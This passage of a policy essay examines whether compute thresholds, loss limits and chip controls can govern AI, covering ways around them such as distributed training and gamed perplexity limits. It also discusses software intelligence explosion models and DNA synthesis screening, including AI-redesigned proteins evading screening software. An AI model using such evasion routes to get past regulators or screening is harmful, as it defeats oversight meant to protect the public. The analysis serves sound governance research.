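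But even in the top row, the cap doesn't keep models' ability fixed. Controls on uranium work partly because engineers can't cut the minimum amount needed for a chain reaction by two-thirds every year. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for the computing needed to train a model of a given ability.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released figures that bear on how fast AI is improving. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the company's record of pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. This measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so a lower number is better.

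*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten. It also reports that two broad indexes of AI ability show no matching break in their trends.

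Multiplying the yearly factors in the erosion table by seven would be a mistake, because the chart plots loss against release dates and can't separate better algorithms from bigger training runs. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that when it solved the problem, it could use two years of research and a stock of unused computing power at once. If so, part of the speed-up will end when the backlog runs out. The figures are still a reason not to assume that progress will continue at its pace of 2012 to 2023.

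Limits could also be based on loss instead of FLOP. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A better pretraining algorithm can provide a way around a compute threshold, but it would bring a developer to a limit on loss sooner, because loss depends on both the compute and the ideas used in training.

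Developers could get around a limit on loss in other ways. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic with the company's own loss curve and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a major part of post-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and from models that reason at length, so a limit on loss would have missed it.

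Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could cheat a limit on perplexity. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also worry about "overhang", the build-up of unused discoveries if companies keep finding better algorithms that the limit stops them from using. A thief could take these discoveries, or a company that left the agreement could apply them all at once. A compute cap has the same problem, which is another reason to restrict research as well. They still support a limit on perplexity, because even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare.

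### Copying the finished model

Training thresholds have a second weakness, which would exist even if algorithms stopped improving, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, while the finished model runs on a few.

According to Barnett, the weights of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold such a model, and the MIRI draft would let anyone keep 16 without monitoring. A cluster of 10,000 H100s that had just trained the model could hold more than 750 copies of it.

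Using a model also gets cheaper every year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Some of that came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, and they attributed a factor of about 3 to better algorithms. So a cap meant to stop people from running a dangerous model would have to cover smaller and more common hardware each year.

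Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem. Developers spread training over many chips and save intermediate versions, so many copies exist before training ends. Even a government that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Limits on chips could still matter after training. Some models do better when they have more computing time for each problem. If a dangerous task required thousands of chips running for weeks, only large clusters could do it. A stolen copy on 13 chips could do much less than the same model in a data centre. Such limits would protect more against harms that take a great deal of work than against harms that take just one good answer.

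### How governments could lose the option

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. The paper starts from a regime like the MIRI draft and argues that its threshold works only if advanced models need large clusters that inspectors can monitor and every model below the threshold is harmless. Barnett then describes 15 ways the regime could fail and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

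Most AI computing power now sits in a fairly small number of large data centres, but smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips more widely, and a government that expects a ban might secretly stockpile them. Barnett thinks a wide spread of chips would be hard to reverse. New chips are easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories can make them.

Distributed training, which splits one job among many sites, would be another way to get around the count. Matching a data centre with 10,000 chips would take 625 clusters of 16. Each owner could stay within the size limit while together they trained a model far above the threshold, and an inspector who checked each site separately would find nothing wrong. The method is awkward because distant sites exchange data slowly, but large AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish improvements. Barnett suggests limiting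 the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. This is probably the most secure judgment in the paper, because ideas are non-rival: any number of people can use the same one at once. A government can't make researchers everywhere forget a method, though it could collect chips again after a mistake, at great expense. Barnett concludes that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research. Such limits are easier to picture while few people can advance the field, and would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

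Political obstacles could also remove the option. People and businesses may come to depend on AI, and the companies that sell it may gain influence. A rival state may refuse inspections of its military sites. Barnett considers several of these obstacles reversible, and mentions the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust.

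The failures also make one another worse. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for training, so a few thousand missing chips matter more. Inspectors also have to visit smaller sites, which makes governments less willing to let them in. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and therefore recommends acting early by tracking chips, steering small customers toward rented computing, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated and making developers report what their models can do. These steps are a fairly small burden compared with a ban. The case for acting early depends on Barnett's judgment about which losses are permanent, and the evidence for that judgment is limited except for algorithms and copied models.

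### Does staying ahead limit the harm?

A defender of compute limits can answer that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips. Researchers often use the term "effective compute" for the actual computing multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Suppose a leading developer trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower with 10²³. If both become 20 times as efficient, the leader still has 1,000 times as much effective compute as the follower.

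The gap could even widen. In an invented example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a technique improves efficiency 1.1 times in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times in one of 10²⁵. Limiting a follower's chips might therefore keep it in second place, even though nothing limits how capable it eventually becomes.

Limits on computing power preserve a leader's advantage only if they apply to followers and not to the leader, as export controls do. A cap on everyone narrows the gap. The MIRI draft caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and 16 unmonitored chips could do a fifth of that in a year.

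Even where the ranking holds, a follower eventually reaches the leader's present ability. A follower with a thousandth of the leader's compute gets there in about six years if the compute required for that ability falls by a factor of 3 a year, and in a little over two years if it falls by a factor of 20. The delay is useful if the leader, or somebody with access to the leader's models, can use it to prepare. In computer security, the owner of a stronger model can find and repair flaws before people with weaker models discover them, so an attacker's place in the ranking matters a good deal.

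With biological weapons, a model's absolute capability matters more than how it compares with other models. If a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, the existence of a better model doesn't make it less helpful. Epoch AI describes the worry that soon after leading models reach that point, novices will have enough computing power to train such a model themselves. A stronger model might design a vaccine in time, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it, which also takes scarce resources.

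A ranking also does not limit the leader, which could cause harm deliberately or lose control of its own system. The ranking lasts only while the leader's weights stay secret, because a follower who steals them catches up at once without training anything.

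## AI research with a fixed supply of computing power

A cap on training would stay effective longer if it also slowed the search for better algorithms. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and these experiments use the same chips as finished models. So a government that limited the chips might slow the growth of knowledge without forbidding any research.

AI systems now do part of AI research. Forecasters use the term "software intelligence explosion" for a scenario in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on the same hardware. Many who doubt that this could happen think that even if a company could run as many AI researchers as it liked, those researchers would run short of computing power for experiments. Capping chips would slow research only if the doubters are right about this.

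### A formula for researchers and chips

Much of the debate relies on a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r).

Y is the pace at which algorithms improve, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is the amount of thinking that people and AI systems put into research. All three equal 1 today. The weight a, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much K counts relative to L. The exponent r (unrelated to the yearly factor in the last section) sets how easily one input can replace the other. It cannot exceed 1, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r).

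If r is negative, L^r shrinks as L grows. With unlimited researchers the second term disappears, which leaves

Y = [aK^r]^(1/r) = a^(1/r) × K.

With a = 0.5 and today's chips, this ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or nearly 6 times today's pace, if r is −0.4, and 0.5^(−5), or 32 times, if r is −0.2. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a), which has no ceiling. The table gives the pace of progress, as a multiple of today's, for increasing amounts of research labor.

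| r | Elasticity | 100 times the labor | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 36 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |

The values in the first column of results differ by less than a factor of three. A company that had multiplied its research labor by 100 would therefore still have trouble telling whether it would later hit a ceiling.

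The ceiling is proportional to K, so a cap on computing could greatly slow research if r is well below zero. If a government cut experimental computing to a tenth of today's level, the ceiling at r = −0.4 would fall to 0.57 times the present pace, and no number of AI researchers could make up the difference. At r = −0.2, the ceiling would fall to 3.2 times the present pace. At r = 0, ten times as much research labor would exactly offset the cut.

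Unlimited labor is a thought experiment, because AI researchers also run on chips. A cap on all chips limits both inputs, and halving both K and L halves Y for any value of r. But better algorithms let the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers, so L can keep growing under a cap.

Even with a low limit on the pace of discovery, discoveries accumulate. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year at today's pace of research. At 5.7 times that pace, it would fall more than 400,000-fold in a year, unless new ideas became much harder to find. A bottleneck in computing power could therefore prevent an intelligence explosion and still make a training-compute threshold useless within months.

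### The case for a bottleneck

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that the need to run experiments would slow AI researchers down. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that an explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort was the only input, but research also needs data from experiments. Among several software fields, AI had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, each three to four times a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though Epoch AI concedes that it doesn't show how far extra thinking could replace them.

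The article uses a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing was 0.7, which corresponds to an r of about −0.4. With an elasticity that low, Epoch AI expects an explosion to end before software becomes ten times as efficient. It also notes that programming libraries, coding tools and laboratory equipment have automated a lot of research work but sped up science only modestly.

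Epoch AI knows of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself, which has little in common with manufacturing products such as washing machines. It describes its evidence as low in quality and allows that the true elasticity might be 1 or more. It uses this evidence as a starting point in the absence of better data, and on that basis considers an explosion unlikely.

### Cheaper experiments

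Tom Davidson's reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), gives several reasons to distrust the number from manufacturing. Economists usually measure r where the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, which may differ a lot from the effect of making workers smarter or faster. And r tends to be closer to zero in estimates over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit whichever input is plentiful. That takes people years, but fast-thinking AI systems might do it in days or weeks.

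For a cap on chips, the most important reply is that K in the formula should stand for the number of experiments, since researchers need chips only to run experiments. More efficient algorithms get more out of each chip in research, as they do in training. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The ceiling on the pace of research therefore rises with every improvement. At r = −0.4, a tenfold gain in efficiency would lift it from 5.7 times today's pace to 57 times.

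A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, such as those using 1% of a company's computing. The company will use its better algorithms to build stronger models, so it can't run more of these large experiments than before. Forethought objects that for ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell sharply, but algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a good objection, although the number of researchers also grew in those years, which may have partly hidden the effect of having fewer large experiments.

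Davidson concludes that r is probably between −0.2 and 0. This estimate depends largely on the judgment that trillions of superintelligent researchers could surely speed up progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold, by designing better experiments, stopping failures early and working at smaller scales. Davidson bases this judgment partly on conversations with AI researchers, and acknowledges that a skeptic could assume a lower maximum speedup. Davidson puts the chance of an explosion at 10–40%, defining an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

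One of the note's arguments is that enough AI researchers could in principle do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running the experiment. This argument is weaker against a cap on all chips than against Epoch AI, because the researchers would need chips to do the arithmetic, and the cap would cover those too.

### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research directly. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should respond by buying much more computing per employee, and the size of the response gives the elasticity.

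In the first specification, a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing was associated with 2.58% more research computing per employee. An elasticity of 2.58 means an r of about 0.6, with no ceiling. The second specification counts experiments the size of the company's largest models and gives an elasticity of −0.10. Theory rules out a negative value, but with a standard error of 0.18 the estimate is not statistically different from zero. At zero, researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses, and extra researchers add nothing.

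The same purchases support both answers because the two specifications use different prices. One uses the price of an arithmetic operation, which fell sharply relative to pay. The other uses the price of an experiment on a frontier-sized model, which rose because the models grew so quickly. Companies spent a rising share of their money on computing, which means they were replacing people with computing under the first specification, but paying more for experiments they couldn't do without under the second.

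The data can't show which description is right. Nobody outside the companies knew how much computing went into research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that every company in every year used one-third as much computing for research as for training. An error in the ratio would not matter if it stayed the same over time, but fixing the ratio also fixes the number of frontier experiments, which is the input that the second specification is about. A later estimate, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), attributes 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, although the categories may not match.

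There is also evidence against the first specification. If it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the elasticity, but the elasticity fell sharply. The data supporting both specifications are weak, because the headcounts include staff who do no research and many of the salaries come from job advertisements.

The difference matters a great deal to a regulator. With an elasticity of 2.58, a company with plenty of AI researchers could work around a shortage of chips. With an elasticity near zero, research would slow in proportion to any fall in the number of experiments. But the second specification measures that number as research computing divided by the computing in a frontier training run. A threshold that shrank the largest training runs but left research computing alone would therefore let companies run more frontier-size experiments, and algorithms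 might improve faster than before.

### What past discoveries needed

For *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. Barnett worked out from the original publications how much computing power each innovation had taken, and asked how many of them researchers could still have made under a cap on computing power.

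About half would have been possible for a team with eight H100 chips, and about half for a team limited to the total computing that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model. The Transformer and all the comparison models in its paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, and its inventors used one machine with eight older chips. A single H100 running at 40% of its top speed could repeat the work in 28 hours.

A cap on total operations and a cap on the number of chips block different discoveries. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, and researchers can check that the answer is unchanged without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s for a short time, so a limit of eight chips would have blocked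 it even though a limit on total operations would have allowed it.

The catalogue may overstate how well caps would work. Researchers with few chips could run them for longer or give up on bad ideas sooner, and they would probably look for innovations that take little compute to test. In other ways the catalogue may understate the effect of caps, because published papers leave out most failed experiments and often the later work of confirming that a method still helps in large models. The catalogue also omits whatever the closed laboratories have kept secret and every advance in post-training.

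Counting the innovations in Barnett's list also gives each one equal weight, which matters if a few account for most of the progress. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article for Epoch AI, researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate, and that nobody could have simply scaled them up from smaller versions. A cap that allowed half the innovations in Barnett's list might therefore block considerably more than half of the gains.

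The computing used per innovation has also been rising, by a factor of about 2.5 a year if innovations that used negligible amounts are left out. Barnett calculates that if the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, so caps near those levels could begin to slow research. This is more hopeful for regulators, though the trend may reflect how much computing researchers had available more than how much they needed. Barnett also thinks that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

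Some algorithms, like the Transformer, save more computing power in large training runs than in small ones, and others may be useless without large runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two rules for an AI system's capability, C, where A is the quality of its algorithms and T is the computing power used to train it. Under C = A × T, better algorithms always help, but under C = min(A, T) × T, they stop helping once A reaches T, so capability can't exceed T². If T is capped at 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 lifts capability from 100 to 10,000 under the first rule and leaves it at 100 under the second.

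The bias toward large training runs could be inherent in algorithms, in which case a cap on training would eventually stop better algorithms from mattering. But developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small models.

### AI models as experimenters

All of this evidence comes from research by people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models use a fixed amount of computing for experiments. Its eight open-ended research tasks cover areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The tested model designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI system, the same one every time, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets at most 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the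 same limits, and the best human attempt on each task set the standard.

A model that reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months up to December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since.

At the recent rate, a model would make up for a tenfold cut in chip time in about ten months, so the cap would be very short-lived. But the multiplier describes time on a single chip, and an AI company runs many experiments in parallel on thousands of chips, where the gains could be larger or smaller.

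The models' final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of acceleration. Models have therefore improved more in how quickly they reach a good result than in how good their final results are. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. None contained a truly new component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, which suggests that 40 hours on one chip leaves little room for them.

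The tasks are also easier than real research because the researcher gets a quick and reliable score for every attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by about half, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

One experiment comes close to testing whether thinking can replace computing. An earlier model, Opus 5.0, had to think at length between its own experiments, and it began to write down predictions and set conditions for abandoning a run. It used its chip time 1.38 times as efficiently as it had without the extra thinking. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no true effect, and the extra thinking raised the total cost by 53%. Thinking also uses chips, so a cap on all computing would force a company to choose between thinking and running experiments.

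### Two models of self-improvement

Two economics papers from 2026 are about whether AI progress could accelerate with no growth in chips or human researchers. If it could, freezing the supply of chips wouldn't prevent acceleration.

The condition in Cunningham and colleagues is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1.

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set it at 1, because both had been tripling every year.
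- The effect of efficiency on capability is 6.5. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, and a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
- The effect of capability on research effort is the quantity nobody has measured well.

The product exceeds 1 if the last quantity is above 1/6.5, meaning that each extra point makes research at least about 15% more productive. Over roughly 16 points of progress, Anthropic's engineers reported going from no clear benefit to a fourfold gain in productivity, or 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining, but that its effect on further progress is growing.

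This result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in one estimate cited in the paper, the return to research is log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and there are signs of such growth. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

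Cunningham and colleagues left the skill of choosing experiments for later work, and Jaffe and Sherburn added their own measurements of it to the model. On their tasks, each point of capability is equivalent to having about 15% more computing for experiments, and this multiplier doubles every 4.6 points. Whether progress would feed itself depends on how much better AI researchers are worth relative to more of them, and Cunningham and colleagues give a range for this value. In a laboratory where AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would feed itself over most of that range. If people still received a third of the spending, it would do so only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. These results assume that skill at frontier research improves as fast as skill at small tasks on one chip.

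*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research a chip produces on those tasks. An intelligence explosion needs both to grow fast enough. If only efficiency grows, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Growth in capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the number of AI researchers.

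Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability and efficiency, both of which must exceed 1 for an explosion. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, which only just passes. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs. That percentage reflects only the spread of weak and conflicting data, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power used for experiments, so 49% is too high if experiments are a serious bottleneck.

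The number of chips doesn't appear in either condition. In this model, having fewer chips slows progress, but progress still accelerates eventually if the conditions hold. A cap on chips would delay that acceleration, and the length of the delay would depend on how far below current levels the cap was set.

Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to slow AI should target efficiency instead. At the central estimate, reducing the return to efficiency by about 6% would prevent an explosion, however fast capability grew. But efficiency depends largely on algorithms, which inspectors cannot count the way they count chips. Estimates of how fast efficiency is growing differ by a factor of about ten, so a government aiming for a 6% reduction could not tell whether it had succeeded.

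## DNA synthesisers and 3D printers: controlling the machines that make things from files

A DNA synthesiser makes a strand of DNA from a text file, and a 3D printer makes a solid object from a file that describes its shape. People can copy the files freely and send them across a border in seconds, so governments have begun to regulate the machines instead.

These rules require a check of each file before the machine makes the object. They don't limit quantity, as a training threshold does. A cap on how much DNA a laboratory may buy would achieve little, because living cells can copy a very small amount into a large one. No practical cap on guns would prevent murder either, since one gun is enough to commit it.

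### What a DNA sequence needs before it can do harm

Scientists have published the genetic sequences of many dangerous organisms, and anyone can download them. To do harm with one, a person must get somebody to make the DNA and then get it working in living cells, which takes a laboratory, materials and practical skill. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a paper on the safety of AI-designed proteins, calls synthesis "a key choke point" because it is where digital designs become physical. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its close relative RNA.)

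Most laboratories have bought their DNA online from specialist companies. In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of a dangerous virus's DNA from a company that had not vetted the order adequately. The policy review *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes how a group of suppliers, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, responded by promoting checks on orders and customers. These checks remained largely voluntary for many years.

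Suppliers screen each order by checking who the customer is and using software to compare the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Vaccine researchers have good reasons to order DNA from dangerous viruses, so when a sequence matches the list, the supplier can ask for evidence of a legitimate purpose before deciding whether to ship, refuse or report the order.

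A dangerous DNA order may be no larger than a harmless one, in which case a cap on order size would not stop it. Screening can still work as long as the supplier can tell dangerous orders and buyers from harmless ones.

### Screening rules in the US, the UK and the EU

| Place | Rule | Who or what it covers | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers who want to sell to them | Taking effect in stages, fully from October 2027 |
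| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | All suppliers and users | Advisory |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Listed synthetic sequences and sensitive technologies | Not yet law |

The White House issued the American policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who takes federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

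The policy replaces a 2024 framework, which was also a condition of federal funding but largely let suppliers vouch for their own compliance. NIST will now test suppliers, partly by posing as an attacker. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy applies only where federal money is involved. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone. But a company with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and it can undercut competitors that do.

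Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a news story in *Science*, reports several American experts' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy, but worried that somebody could divide an order among several suppliers so that none of them saw enough to object. Small computing clusters could stay below a training cap in the same way. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that people can alter existing DNA instead of ordering new DNA.

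Only Congress could extend the duty to every supplier. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require everyone who sells to American customers to screen, with audits and adversarial tests. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), lists a House bill that was introduced on 31 August and is still in committee. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA companies in signing an open letter for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

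British guidance covers more people than the American policy but has less force. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, which compares the two countries, reports that the British guidance applies to all suppliers and users, including resellers. Under the guidance, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask for updated details every 18 months. For some sequences, they should also ask for proof that the customer may legally have them.

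The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers first debated the regulation in June 2026 and agreed a position only on an accompanying directive. The proposal lists sequences whose sale would need controls and records. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), which advises the EU's lawmakers, wants buyers to be licensed too, as governments do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Until the EU acts, national rules differ. French law now lists synthetic DNA alongside natural pathogens, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that France has not told suppliers how to screen for it.

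Gaps in screening matter because a buyer needs only one supplier who doesn't check. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80% of companies that sell DNA or synthesisers to screen both orders and customers. At 80%, a buyer who picked a company at random would usually be screened, but one who knew which companies didn't screen could avoid it every time. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public statements to leave buyers unsure which companies might let an order through.

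Cost is a weaker excuse for not screening than it used to be. *Closing the implementation gap*, which argues for a common European system, mentions that IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, gives away screening software. Suppliers still have to pay staff to investigate matches.

### Screening software and AI-redesigned proteins

Screening software looks for DNA sequences that resemble known threats. DNA matters largely because cells make proteins from it, and AI design tools can propose a protein with a different sequence that might do the same job. Screening could miss the new sequence, much as a search for the wording of a banned text would miss a paraphrase.

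In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used freely available AI software to redesign known dangerous proteins and tested whether the designs could get past the screening. The team ran more than 75,000 variants through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*, a German news report on the paper. Thousands went undetected, according to Microsoft's summary of the study.

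The team then worked with the companies to repair the software before publishing in *Science*. In a second test, the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, the engineering news site GlobalSpec reports. These were the variants that the team judged most likely to keep the original function, so 97% isn't the detection rate for all 75,000. The researchers didn't make any of the proteins for this test, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have worked.

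The patch was itself information, so once somebody had written it, every supplier could use it at almost no cost. Non-rivalry therefore helped the defenders too. Even software that misses 3% of dangerous sequences would still flag almost anyone who submitted many of them, and the new American policy requires verified screeners to report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.

The same study shows why suppliers can't treat screening as finished. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, said it would be harder to predict dangerous proteins that nobody has made yet. A list of known threats can't include such proteins, however good the matching software is.

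### What novices managed in a laboratory

Even a person with the right DNA needs laboratory skill, and a common worry is that AI could coach beginners in it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the largest randomised trial of its kind, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

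The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

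The five tasks together modelled making a virus from a known sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Participants received a goal for each task and access to a fully equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety and, before the random assignment, in how to use language models. They had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

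| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended regularly | 62.5% | 79.7% |

On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, the AI group had one fewer success than the other group. AI seems to have helped with growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. But the difference between the groups just missed the usual standard of statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) and met it only among regular attenders.

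Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The AI group did get further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a higher share of participants in the AI group reached the step.

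The AI models often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and a beginner may not notice such mistakes. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle equipment teaches more than reading about it. This fits James Frank's view that bomb designers' practical understanding is harder to pass on than their blueprints.

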